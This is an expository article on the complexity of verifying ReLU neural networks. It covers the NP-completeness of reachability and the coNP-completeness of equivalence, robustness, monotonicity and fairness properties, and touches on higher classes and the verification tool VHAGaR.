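# Neural network verification problems harder than NP

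## Complexity classes and the basic network verification problem

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network has a stated property on every input in some region. For example, the property might be that no small change to a picture of a stop sign makes the network label it as a speed limit sign. Verification belongs to formal methods, the field of computer science that proves systems correct. Testing and adversarial attacks look for violations one at a time and cannot guarantee that there are none, as Sälzer and Lange note in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). Exact verification can give that guarantee, but the known algorithms scale badly to large networks. Complexity theory helps determine how much of this difficulty is inherent in the problem rather than due to the algorithms.

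The simplest verification question is whether some allowed input produces a forbidden output. For ReLU networks, this question is NP-complete, which makes it as hard as a large family of classical search problems. Many other questions concern all inputs at once, an exact distance, a hidden trigger, the fraction of inputs that fail, or faults in the stored weights. Several of these are complete for classes that most theorists believe are larger than NP.

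### Networks, specifications and reachability

A ReLU network is a layered network whose nodes each take a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, add a constant called the bias, and replace a negative result by zero. A node with incoming values $y_1,\dots,y_k$, weights $w_1,\dots,w_k$ and bias $b$ therefore has the value

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1y_1+\dots+w_ky_k+b),\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(t)=\max(0,t).$$

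Weights and biases are rational numbers. A node is active on an input if its weighted sum plus bias is positive, and inactive if this total is negative. If the total is zero, the node can be described as either.

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives a small example with three hidden nodes, which compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$. The output is the first plus the second minus the third, which equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+x_2=\max(x_1,x_2)$. Since $t=\mathrm{ReLU}(t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$ for any $t$, two ReLU nodes can also replace any identity node, which outputs its weighted sum unchanged. Definitions differ on whether output nodes apply the ReLU, but this does not affect the results below.

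Running time is measured relative to the length of the input, so the size of a network needs a definition. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) defines it as the number of neurons times the largest bit-size of any weight or bias. Numerators and denominators are written in binary, so the weight 1/1024 takes about a dozen bits rather than a thousand. "Polynomial time" means time bounded by a polynomial in the sum of this size and the bit-size of the specification.

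A specification is a list of linear inequalities with rational coefficients. Inequalities on the inputs can describe a box, or all images in which no pixel differs from a given image by more than a fixed amount. They cannot describe a Euclidean ball, because its definition squares the unknowns. Inequalities on the outputs can express that class 2 scores at least as high as class 1, written $y_1-y_2\le 0$. The reachability problem is to decide, given a network and a specification, whether some input that meets the input constraints produces an output that meets the output constraints. If the output constraints describe unsafe behaviour, a "yes" answer means that the network can behave unsafely on an allowed input.

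### P, NP and coNP

Complexity classes are mostly sets of decision problems, which have a yes or no answer. P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, and NP contains the problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time (Allender, Loui and Regan, 2012). More precisely, each yes-instance of an NP problem has a certificate of polynomial length that passes a polynomial-time check, and no certificate passes for a no-instance. In coNP, each no-instance has such a certificate, and no certificate passes for a yes-instance.

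The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a 3-CNF (3-conjunctive normal form) formula satisfies every clause. Such a formula is an "and" of clauses, each of which is an "or" of three literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. A satisfying assignment is the certificate, so 3-SAT is in NP, and deciding whether a formula has no satisfying assignment is in coNP.

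Questions about networks can be classified in the same way. Checking whether the output on one given rational input meets the specification is in P. Reachability is in NP, although the proof needs more care than the definition suggests. Deciding whether every allowed input gives an allowed output is in coNP, since a single bad input shows that the answer is no.

A polynomial-time reduction from one problem to another is a polynomial-time algorithm that converts each instance of the first into an instance of the second with the same answer. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Membership gives an upper bound on the problem's difficulty, and hardness gives a lower bound. Since 3-SAT is NP-complete, reducing it to another problem proves that problem NP-hard.

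coNP-complete problems are the complements of NP-complete problems, not a level above them. A program that decides exactly whether an unsafe output is reachable also decides whether all unsafe outputs are unreachable, since the user can simply reverse its answer. The two problems differ in what a user can check afterwards. When an unsafe output is reachable, the program can print an input that reaches it. When none is reachable, no known form of proof is always short. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues, 2017) describes a solver that, in the worst case, splits on every ReLU and refutes each resulting case separately, and $s$ ReLUs allow up to $2^s$ cases. If any coNP-complete problem were in NP, then NP and coNP would be the same class, which most theorists doubt.

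### The larger classes

Oracles and alternating quantifiers are two ways to build larger classes from NP. An oracle is a subroutine assumed to answer any question in a given class in one step. NP problems have the form "there exists an object of polynomial size that passes a check", and coNP problems have the form "all objects pass". Two alternating blocks of quantifiers give the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, three give the third, and so on. Consecutive quantifiers of the same kind count as one block, so a property of the form "for all inputs $x$ and for all inputs $x'$" can still be in coNP. The class $\Sigma_2^p$ in the table is the same as NP with an NP oracle, where the machine guesses the first object and then calls the oracle to decide the "for all" part.

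| Class | Contents | A network question in the class |
|---|---|---|
| DP | Conjunctions of one NP question and one coNP question | Is 7 exactly the largest output over the input region? |
| $\Sigma_2^p$ | "There is a $p$ such that for all $x$ …" | Is there a patch of pixel values that forces class $j$ on every image carrying it? |
| $\Pi_2^p$ | "For all $x$ there is a $p$ such that …" | Does every patch leave some image outside class $j$? |
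| #P | Functions that count the certificates of an NP problem | How many 0/1 inputs violate the specification? |
| PP | Are more than half of the candidates certificates? | Do more than half of the 0/1 inputs violate it? |
| PSPACE | Problems solvable with polynomial memory | Does a network computing in fixed-width machine arithmetic meet a specification on the bits of its numbers? |
| $\exists\mathbb R$ | Problems that reduce in polynomial time to asking whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a real solution | Can the weights drift within given intervals so that some input gives an unsafe output? |

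The DP entry splits into "some input gives at least 7" and "no input gives more than 7". For that row and the two counting rows, the table indicates only membership, which follows directly from the definitions. Completeness theorems support the examples in three other rows. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) proves that the patch question is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete when pixel values come from a finite list, and that the drifting-weights question is $\exists\mathbb R$-complete. It also cites a PSPACE-completeness theorem by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer for finite-width arithmetic.

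The class $\exists\mathbb R$ is the least familiar of these. Its model problem is deciding whether a sentence $\exists x_1,\dots,x_n\in\mathbb R:\Phi(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ is true, where $\Phi$ combines polynomial equations and inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". Its complement is $\forall\mathbb R$. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) surveys the problems complete for $\exists\mathbb R$, many of them in computational geometry, graph drawing and game theory. The difference from NP comes from multiplying unknowns. If a linear system with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one with few digits. Polynomial equations can force a solution to be irrational, as $x^2=2$ does, or gigantic. For example, squaring 2 thirty times gives a number with more than a billion binary digits. Such solutions cannot be written out as certificates.

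### What "harder than NP" means

Several inclusions between these classes have proofs:

$$\mathrm P\subseteq \mathrm{NP}\cap\mathrm{coNP},\qquad \mathrm{NP}\cup\mathrm{coNP}\subseteq \mathrm{DP}\subseteq \Sigma_2^p\cap\Pi_2^p\subseteq\mathrm{PSPACE},$$
$$\mathrm{NP}\cup\mathrm{coNP}\subseteq\mathrm{PP}\subseteq\mathrm{PSPACE},\qquad \mathrm{NP}\subseteq\exists\mathbb R\subseteq\mathrm{PSPACE}.$$

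PP lies in PSPACE because a program can check all candidates one after another, reusing the same memory and keeping only a running count. NP lies in PP because we can pad the list of candidates with an equal number of dummies that always pass, so that more than half of the longer list passes exactly when at least one genuine certificate exists. Toda's theorem goes much further, showing that a polynomial-time algorithm with a PP oracle can solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. *Recognition of Unit Segment and Polyline Graphs is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2024) states the two inclusions for $\exists\mathbb R$ and mentions oracle results suggesting that $\exists\mathbb R$ and PSPACE differ. *Some structural complexity results for ∃ℝ* (2025) describes the exact position of $\exists\mathbb R$ between NP and PSPACE as wide open.

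None of these inclusions is known to be strict. P is conjectured to be smaller than NP, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* counts this and similar separations among the field's important open problems. Nobody has ruled out even P = PSPACE, which would make all the decision classes above equal.

A claim that some verification problem is harder than NP is therefore always conditional. A $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problem, for example, is outside NP unless the entire polynomial hierarchy collapses to NP. If P equalled NP, then coNP, DP and all levels of the hierarchy would also equal P. PP, $\exists\mathbb R$ and PSPACE are not known to collapse to P under that assumption, so hardness for those three classes would still be some evidence that a problem is not in P.

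On 23 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that dates from 1979. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), such a proof does not by itself imply P ≠ NP, and no full independent review by human mathematicians was public yet. Hardness results that assume P ≠ NP therefore remain conditional.

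### Reachability is in NP

The natural certificate for reachability is an input that produces the forbidden output. Sälzer and Lange (2021) gave a shorter proof of membership in NP by guessing which ReLUs are active instead.

Suppose the network has $s$ ReLU nodes. The certificate is a string of $s$ bits, one per node, called an activation pattern. Let $z_v$ be the weighted sum plus bias at node $v$, and let $y_v$ be the node's value. Each node whose bit is 1 gets the constraints $z_v\ge 0$ and $y_v=z_v$; each node whose bit is 0 gets $z_v\le 0$ and $y_v=0$. Every $z_v$ is a fixed linear combination of values in the previous layer, so these constraints are linear in $x$ and $y$. Together with the input and output specifications they form a linear program, and polynomial-time algorithms decide whether a linear program has a solution. Any solution contains a real input on which the network's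 activations match the pattern. Conversely, any input that satisfies both specifications has an activation pattern whose linear program has a solution. Reachability is therefore in NP.

For example, the procedure can check whether the output of Bollig's maximum network can be 2 or more when both inputs lie in $[0,1]$. If the first two nodes are active and the third is inactive, the output equals $x_1$, so the linear program contains both $x_1\le1$ and $x_1\ge2$, which contradict each other. If only the second node is active, the output equals $x_2$ and the same contradiction appears. The other six patterns are also infeasible, so the answer is no, and this method has to check all eight linear programs to establish that.

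The proof also shows, as Sälzer and Lange observe, that reachability is in P if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound, because there are then only constantly many activation patterns to try. The hardness therefore comes from the number of ReLUs rather than the size of the input space. The proof also works with strict inequalities, because linear programs that mix strict and non-strict constraints are still solvable in polynomial time. Wurm uses this to show that the universal question is in coNP. The certificate for a violation is an activation pattern plus the index of the output inequality that fails, and the failure of $c\cdot y\le d$ is the strict inequality $c\cdot y>d$.

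Katz and colleagues (2017) used the input itself as the certificate, which is verified by running the network on it and checking the output. This takes time polynomial in the length of the input numbers, but their proof doesn't bound that length, and membership in NP requires a certificate of polynomial length. The 2021 repair avoided the problem by using a different certificate. Its journal version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), also supplies the missing bound. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose bit-size is polynomial in the size of the program. Applied to the linear program for a correct activation pattern, this result shows that a sufficiently short input exists, so the 2017 claim was correct and its original certificate works.

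Practical solvers often encode each ReLU with one 0/1 variable in a mixed-integer linear program. Sälzer and Lange point out that this encoding does not yield a quicker general proof of membership in NP, because it needs, for each node, a constant larger than any value the node can take. In general, such constants exist only if the input specification bounds every input.

### Reachability is NP-hard

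To prove hardness, one turns a 3-CNF formula into a network with one input per variable, so that some input reaches a target output exactly when the formula is satisfiable. However, network inputs are real numbers, and linear constraints can confine them to $[0,1]$ but not to just 0 and 1, because the solutions of linear inequalities form a convex set.

Katz and colleagues tried to force each input $x\in[0,1]$ close to 0 or 1. They added nodes that compute $\max(0,\varepsilon-x)+\max(0,x-1+\varepsilon)$ for a tiny $\varepsilon$ and required the result to lie between 0 and $\varepsilon$. Sälzer and Lange noticed that every $x$ in $[0,1]$ meets this requirement; for example, $x=2\varepsilon$ gives 0. If every input is 1/2, each literal has the value 1/2, each clause of three literals adds up to 3/2, and the clause node, which computes $1-\max(0,1-\text{sum})$, outputs 1. All clauses then count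 as satisfied whatever the formula is, so the reduction maps even unsatisfiable formulas to yes-instances.

The 2021 repair replaces the faulty nodes with $\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12-x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)-\tfrac12$, which is zero only at $x=0$ and $x=1$. Katz and colleagues corrected their construction differently in an extended version of their paper. Using the 2021 repair, Sälzer and Lange showed that reachability stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases are limited to zero, one positive number and one negative number.

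### The CNF network

Wurm's 2026 construction allows fractional inputs but gives them no advantage. It converts a 3-CNF formula $\varphi$ with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses into a ReLU network $M_\varphi$, called the CNF network, in linear time.

There is one input $z_a$ for each variable $a$. In the first hidden layer, two ReLU nodes per literal yield the literal's value:

$$\alpha_a=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_a-\tfrac12)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_a-1),\qquad \alpha_{\neg a}=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12-z_a)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-z_a).$$

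As $z_a$ climbs from 1/2 to 1, $\alpha_a$ climbs from 0 to 1, and it is constant outside that stretch. The value $\alpha_{\neg a}$ does the reverse between 0 and 1/2. At most one of the two is above zero, and at $z_a=\tfrac12$ both vanish. The second hidden layer has two ReLU nodes per clause. With $s_C$ the sum of the clause's three literal values, they yield

$$\gamma_C=\mathrm{ReLU}(s_C)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s_C-1),$$

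which is $s_C$ capped at 1, so that a clause with two or three true literals counts no more than a clause with one. The output node adds up the $\gamma_C$. Apart from the inputs, the network has $4n+2m+1$ nodes.

An example is the formula "($a$ or $b$) and (not $a$ or $b$)". Repeating $b$ gives each clause three literals, so the clauses become $C_1=(a\vee b\vee b)$ and $C_2=(\neg a\vee b\vee b)$. The network has two inputs and 13 other nodes. The table omits the value of $\neg b$ because neither clause uses it.

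| $(z_a,z_b)$ | $\alpha_a$ | $\alpha_{\neg a}$ | $\alpha_b$ | $s_{C_1}$ | $s_{C_2}$ | $\gamma_{C_1}$ | $\gamma_{C_2}$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (3/4, 1/4) | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

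The two assignments with $b$ true satisfy both clauses and give 2, while the other two each satisfy one clause and give 1. The point with both inputs at 1/2, the kind of point that made the 2017 reduction fail, now gives 0.

These observations hold for every formula. Round an input by sending each coordinate above 1/2 to 1 and every other coordinate to 0. The network then has three properties:

1. On a 0/1 input, the output is the number of clauses that the corresponding assignment satisfies.
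2. On any real input, the output is at most the number of clauses that the rounded input satisfies. It therefore always lies between 0 and $m$.
3. When every input is 1/2, the output is 0.

The first and third follow directly from the literal values. For the second, if a clause is false after rounding, each positive literal $a$ in it has $z_a\le\tfrac12$, so $\alpha_a=0$, and each negative literal $\neg a$ has $z_a>\tfrac12$, so $\alpha_{\neg a}=0$. The clause therefore contributes 0, and every other clause contributes at most 1, which gives the bound. The bound need not be tight. For example, the point (1/2, 1/2) rounds to (0, 0), which satisfies one clause, but the output at (1/2, 1/2) is 0. This gap matters when the goal is a low output, but not when it is a high one.

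Reachability is therefore NP-hard, because $\varphi$ is satisfiable exactly when some real input, with no input constraints, gives $M_\varphi\ge m$. A satisfying assignment is such an input by property 1. Conversely, rounding any such input gives an assignment that satisfies all $m$ clauses, by property 2. Since reachability is also in NP, it is NP-complete.

In this reduction, the network's largest output is $m$ if $\varphi$ is satisfiable and at most $m-1$ otherwise. Wurm shows that when some inputs are fixed at 0 or 1 and the rest vary, the largest output is $m$ if the fixed values extend to a satisfying assignment and at most $m-1$ otherwise. Wurm also adds one more node, $\mathrm{ReLU}(M_\varphi-(m-1))$. The output of the extended network is 1 at every satisfying assignment and 0 at the point where all inputs are 1/2. If there is no satisfying assignment, the output is 0 everywhere.

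## Questions about all inputs: equivalence, global robustness and monotonicity

Many properties that people want to prove about networks compare two runs. An engineer who compresses a network may want a proof that the small version agrees with the original. A bank may want a proof that a higher income never lowers an applicant's credit score. Robustness on every possible image, rather than around one given image, also compares two runs, because it relates each input to its neighbours. These properties need more inputs and more copies of the network than reachability does, but all their quantifiers are still "for all", so they stay in coNP as long as their conditions are linear.

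### Two runs as one network

Some properties have the form "for all inputs $x$ and $x'$ that meet certain linear constraints, the outputs $N(x)$ and $N'(x')$ meet certain other linear constraints", where $N'$ is either a second network or another copy of $N$. Placing the two side by side gives one ReLU network with input $(x,x')$ and output $(N(x),N'(x'))$. If one network has fewer layers, identity nodes can carry its values forward until the depths match. The property then becomes a universal question about a single network, and such questions are in coNP.

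The certificate for a violation is the same as for one run, except that it contains two activation patterns and its linear program covers $x$, $x'$ and the node values of both runs. For example, take the network that computes $\max(x_1,x_2)$ and the false claim that moving each input by at most 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.05. If the first two nodes are active and the third is inactive in both runs, the outputs are $x_1$ and $x'_1$. The linear program requires $|x_1-x'_1|\le 0.1$, $|x_2-x'_2|\le 0.1$ and $x_1-x'_1>0.05$. One solution is $x=(1,0)$, $x'=(0.9,0)$.

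Wurm's 2026 paper obtains such membership results from a theorem that Sontag proved in 1985. It concerns sentences about real numbers built from addition, rational coefficients, comparisons, Boolean connectives and quantifiers. Deciding sentences with $k$ alternating blocks of quantifiers is complete for the $k$-th level of the polynomial hierarchy. A quantifier-free formula of length linear in the network's size describes all its node values, so a question about a fixed network with $k$ alternating quantifier blocks lies no higher than the $k$-th level. This is only an upper bound, and each hardness claim needs its own proof.

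A quantifier over a short list does not raise a problem's level in the polynomial hierarchy. Wurm (2024) asks whether a network assigns the same class $j$ to every input near a given point. This has the form "there is a $j$ such that for all $x$ …", but $j$ has only as many possible values as the network has outputs. A verifier can try each class in turn, and a certificate for the answer "no" can list one counterexample per class.

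### Exact equivalence

Two networks are equivalent if they compute the same function on all of $\mathbb R^n$. A certificate of non-equivalence consists of an output on which they differ, which network gives the larger value, and an activation pattern for each network. It can be checked with a linear program in which both networks share the input $x$ and their outputs satisfy one strict inequality, so equivalence is in coNP.

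For hardness, let $\varphi$ be a 3-CNF formula with $m$ clauses, and take its CNF network with the extra output node, here called the indicator:

$$I_\varphi(z)=\mathrm{ReLU}(M_\varphi(z)-(m-1)).$$

The network built from a 3-CNF formula $\varphi$ outputs 1 at satisfying assignments and is zero everywhere if there are none. So $\varphi$ is unsatisfiable exactly when this network is equivalent to the one that always outputs 0. Unsatisfiability of 3-CNF formulas is coNP-complete, and the construction takes linear time, so equivalence is coNP-complete.

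An example is the formula with the four clauses "$a$ or $b$", "not $a$ or $b$", "$a$ or not $b$" and "not $a$ or not $b$", each with one literal repeated to make its length three. Every assignment satisfies exactly three of the clauses, so the indicator, which has 18 nodes besides its two inputs, computes the constant 0. Recognising this amounts to proving that the formula is unsatisfiable. The problem is hard even when one of the two networks is trivial.

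### The effect of depth

With a linear output node, the indicator has three hidden layers. The exact depth at which equivalence becomes hard follows from results of Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*. A linear region is, roughly, a part of the input space on which the network computes a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant). They prove that deciding whether a network has more than one linear region takes polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer, but is NP-hard for any fixed number of hidden layers of two or more.

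A short derivation extends these results to equivalence. If $N$ and $N'$ each have one hidden layer, so does their difference $N-N'$. The networks are equivalent exactly when this difference is affine and equals zero at the origin and at the $n$ unit vectors. Each hidden node bends the function along the hyperplane where its weighted sum plus bias is zero. Bends on the same hyperplane can cancel, as in $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2) = x_2$, but bends on different hyperplanes cannot. We can therefore test whether the difference is affine by grouping the nodes by hyperplane and checking that each group's bends sum to zero. This test no longer works with a second hidden layer, because where a second-layer node bends the function depends on which first-layer nodes are active.

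A direct construction, also a derivation from the definitions rather than a published proof, confirms hardness at two hidden layers. Let $d(t)$ be the distance from $t$ to the nearer of 0 and 1, which is a combination of four ReLUs and a constant:

$$d(t)=\tfrac12-\mathrm{ReLU}(t-\tfrac12)-\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12-t)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-1)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-t).$$

Give the literal $a$ the value $z_a$ and the literal $\neg a$ the value $1-z_a$, and let $\ell_C$ be the sum of the three literal values in clause $C$. The network

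$$F(z)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1-3\sum_a d(z_a)-\sum_C\mathrm{ReLU}(1-\ell_C)\Big)$$

has two hidden layers. At a satisfying assignment, both sums vanish and $F=1$. If $\varphi$ is unsatisfiable, rounding any $z$ leaves some clause $C$ false. Each literal in $C$ then has a value of at most $d(z_a)$ for its variable $a$, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-\ell_C)$ is at least $1-3\sum_a d(z_a)$. The expression inside the outer ReLU is then at most 0, so $F$ is zero everywhere.

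### ε-equivalence and top-1 equivalence

A compressed network almost never computes exactly the same function as the original, so practical tools check weaker properties. On a given input region, two networks are ε-equivalent if their outputs always differ by less than $\varepsilon$ in a chosen norm. They are top-1 equivalent if they always give the highest score to the same class. Neither property implies the other. With two classes, the scores (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) are close but rank the classes differently. Doubling all scores keeps the ranking but can change the outputs by any amount.

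Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) proved in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* that ε-equivalence is coNP-complete for every $p$-norm. They reduce from reachability by pairing the given network with a version that also encodes the specification. On a bounded region, membership in coNP can be proved by a convexity argument, even for the Euclidean norm, which squares the unknowns. Once both activation patterns are fixed, the difference of the outputs is affine in $x$, so its norm is convex and reaches its maximum over a polytope at a corner. Corners have coordinates of polynomial bit-size, so a corner can serve as the certificate.

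The complexity of top-1 equivalence was unclear until Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) proved the problem coNP-complete in *Revisiting Differential Verification*. Top-1 equivalence is violated when, on some input, the second network scores another class strictly higher than the class the first network chooses. Because this inequality is strict, they first showed that reachability remains NP-complete when all constraints are strict, and then reduced from that version. The indicator $I_\varphi$ also gives a short proof that both properties are hard. For ε-equivalence with $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$, it is enough to compare $I_\varphi$ with 0. For top-1 equivalence, we can compare a network with the two scores $(I_\varphi,\tfrac12)$ to one with the constant scores $(0,\tfrac12)$. The second network always chooses class 2, and the first does too unless $\varphi$ is satisfiable.

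The 2024 paper also introduces δ-top-1 equivalence, which requires agreement only on inputs where the original network's confidence is at least $\delta$. Confidence is the output of the softmax function, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Teuber and colleagues prove only coNP-hardness for this property. The usual proof of membership in coNP does not apply because softmax uses exponentials, so fixing an activation pattern no longer reduces the search for a violation to a linear program.

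### Global robustness

Global standard robustness requires that nearby inputs have nearby outputs everywhere:

$$\forall x\ \forall x':\quad d(x,x')\le\varepsilon\ \Rightarrow\ d(N(x),N(x'))\le\delta .$$

The local version fixes $x$ and quantifies only over $x'$. Wurm's 2024 paper proves that both versions are coNP-complete when $d$ is the maximum norm, which measures the largest change in any coordinate.

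The hardness proof again uses the CNF network built from a formula $\varphi$. This network outputs 0 when every input is ½, and its largest output is $m$ if $\varphi$ is satisfiable and at most $m-1$ otherwise. With $\delta=m-\tfrac12$, the network is therefore globally robust exactly when $\varphi$ is unsatisfiable. Wurm places no limit on the distance between the two inputs, but $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$ is enough because each corner of the cube is that far from the centre.

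For membership, Wurm gives a chain of reductions that passes through several other problems:

1. **Global robustness to equivalence.** A new network takes inputs $x$ and $y$, converts each $y_i$ into a shift between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, adds the shifts to $x$ to get $x'$, and outputs the amounts by which $N(x)$ and $N(x')$ differ by more than $\delta$. It is equivalent to the zero network exactly when $N$ is robust. The paper's formula for the shift covers only half the intended range, and doubling its factor corrects this.
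2. **Equivalence to local classification robustness.** A combined network outputs $N_i(x)-N'_i(x)$ and $N'_i(x)-N_i(x)$ for every $i$, plus a constant 0. The constant is a largest output on all inputs exactly when $N$ and $N'$ agree.
3. **Local classification robustness to local standard robustness.** For a required class $j$, the sum of all $\mathrm{ReLU}(N_i(x)-N_j(x))$ is zero wherever $j$ has the highest score. The new network must be zero at the centre and stay constant throughout the neighbourhood.
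4. **Local standard robustness to the universal question.** Two copies of the network run side by side, with the input of one fixed at the centre.

The first problem in the chain is coNP-hard and the last is in coNP, so all five are coNP-complete.

Both quantifiers in the definition of global robustness are "for all", so they count as one block and do not put the problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, where it is sometimes placed. A second-level form also needs an "exists" over inputs. One example is "for every input there is a nearby input with a different class", which has the form $\forall\exists$ and describes a network that is nowhere robust. Its negation, "there is an input whose whole neighbourhood shares its class", has the form $\exists\forall$. These questions lie in $\Pi_2^p$ and $\Sigma_2^p$ respectively, but their form alone does not make them complete for those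 classes.

No classifier with a decision boundary can be robust to small perturbations on every input, since some inputs lie right next to the boundary. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) therefore considers only inputs on which one class leads all others by at least a margin $\delta$, and requires that no permitted perturbation changes the class of such an input. This is still a "for all" property of two runs of the network, so it is in coNP when linear constraints describe the perturbation. Such constraints can describe brightness shifts, blackened pixels and bounded changes to each pixel.

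Checking the property is also coNP-hard for bounded pixel changes, as can be derived from the CNF network. Let the two class scores be $M_\varphi$ and the constant $\tfrac14$, let pixels change by up to $\tfrac12$, and set the margin to $m-\tfrac34$. Only a satisfying assignment can give class 1 that margin, and moving from that assignment to the centre of the cube changes the class.

### Global Lipschitz robustness

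A network is globally Lipschitz robust with constant $L$ if $d(N(x),N(x'))\le L\cdot d(x,x')$ for all $x$ and $x'$, so the output changes by at most $L$ times the change in the input. Local Lipschitz robustness requires this only for a fixed $x$ and all $x'$ within a given distance of it. Wurm lists the local version as coNP-complete and the global version as coNP-hard, both for the maximum norm. The printed hardness proof for these two properties contains an error, but the results can still be proved.

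The proof uses a network like the CNF network and the constant $L=2m-1$, on the assumption that the output grows at a steady rate from the centre of the cube to its corners. The sum of literal values in each clause breaks this assumption. For example, the formula that contains all eight clauses on three variables $a$, $b$ and $c$ is unsatisfiable and has $L=15$. When every input moves from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac12+\tfrac16$, the positive literals take the value $\tfrac13$ and the negative ones 0. One clause then contributes 1, three contribute $\tfrac23$ each, three contribute $\tfrac13$ each, and one contributes nothing, so the output rises from 0 to 4 over a distance of $\tfrac16$. This rate of 24 violates the Lipschitz bound even though the formula is unsatisfiable.

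Replacing the sum in each clause by the largest of the three literal values repairs the reduction. A few extra ReLU nodes per clause can compute this maximum. Each clause value then changes at most twice as fast as the input. If $\varphi$ is satisfiable, the output rises from 0 to $m$ over a distance of $\tfrac12$, a rate of $2m$. If $\varphi$ is unsatisfiable, then near any point with no coordinate equal to $\tfrac12$ at least one clause value is constantly 0, so the rate is at most $2(m-1)$. The excluded points are too sparse to allow a higher rate, because the output is continuous. In the example above, the rate falls from 24 to 14.

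The global version is also in coNP. A violation certificate consists of an output, the direction in which it changes too much, and two activation patterns. Requiring this change to exceed $L$ times the largest input change gives two strict linear inequalities for each input coordinate. With the repaired reduction, both versions are therefore coNP-complete for the maximum norm. This conclusion combines Wurm's framework with the derivation above.

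### Monotonicity, non-interference and fairness

Wurm's 2026 paper proves that three further properties are coNP-complete for ReLU networks. Monotonicity means that increasing certain inputs never decreases the output. Non-interference means that two inputs which differ only in their private part give the same output. Counterfactual fairness means that changing a protected attribute, such as a person's sex, and whatever depends on it would not change the decision. Wurm notes that the monotonicity result was already known from research on rules extracted from networks.

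A derivation from the indicator gives a hard instance for all three. Add one input $u$ and consider the network

$$G(z,u)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_\varphi(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(u)\big).$$

If $\varphi$ is unsatisfiable, $G$ is zero everywhere. If $\varphi$ is satisfiable, then at a satisfying assignment $G$ falls from 1 to 0 as $u$ rises from 0 to 1, so the network is not monotone in $u$. It also leaks $u$ if $u$ is private, and if $u$ is a protected attribute on which no other input depends, it treats people differently based on it.

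According to Wurm, the reductions in the other direction let an unmodified equivalence checker decide non-interference, and let an unmodified verifier for the universal question decide monotonicity and counterfactual fairness. The user only has to construct the right network and specification.

### Why a second copy is expensive

Doubling a network does not change the complexity class, because a polynomial in $2s$ is still a polynomial in $s$. It can still greatly increase the worst-case running time of an exact search, because two copies of a network with $s$ ReLUs have up to $2^{2s}$ pairs of activation patterns, the square of the number for one copy. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen describe the same effect in mixed-integer programs, where every ReLU needs one 0/1 variable per copy and the solving time is in general exponential in the number of these variables.

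The tool VHAGaR searches for the smallest margin $\delta$ above which a classifier is globally robust. A standard solver cannot handle the "for all" in the definition of global robustness, so VHAGaR instead maximises $\delta$ over all inputs that have margin at least $\delta$ and a perturbation that changes the class. The solver maintains upper and lower bounds on the answer, so a user can stop it at any time and keep the interval between them.

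VHAGaR reduces the computation added by the second copy by relating it to the first. If the perturbation blackens one pixel, every first-layer node that isn't connected to that pixel has the same value in both copies, so one 0/1 variable can serve for both. For other nodes, the signs of the weights can show which copy has the larger value. The tool also runs an adversarial attack on many inputs at once to find a good lower bound early. On a convolutional network with 540 neurons, trained on MNIST (a standard set of handwritten digits), the plain encoding left a large gap between the bounds after ten minutes. With these additions, the bounds met within 72 seconds.

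With a three-hour timeout, the average gap between VHAGaR's bounds was 1.9 across classifiers for the small-image datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The gap for Marabou, a general-purpose verifier, was 154.7. Both figures are differences between class scores, so their meaning depends on the scale of a network's outputs. This 2024 comparison shows how much the links between the copies helped on networks of that size.

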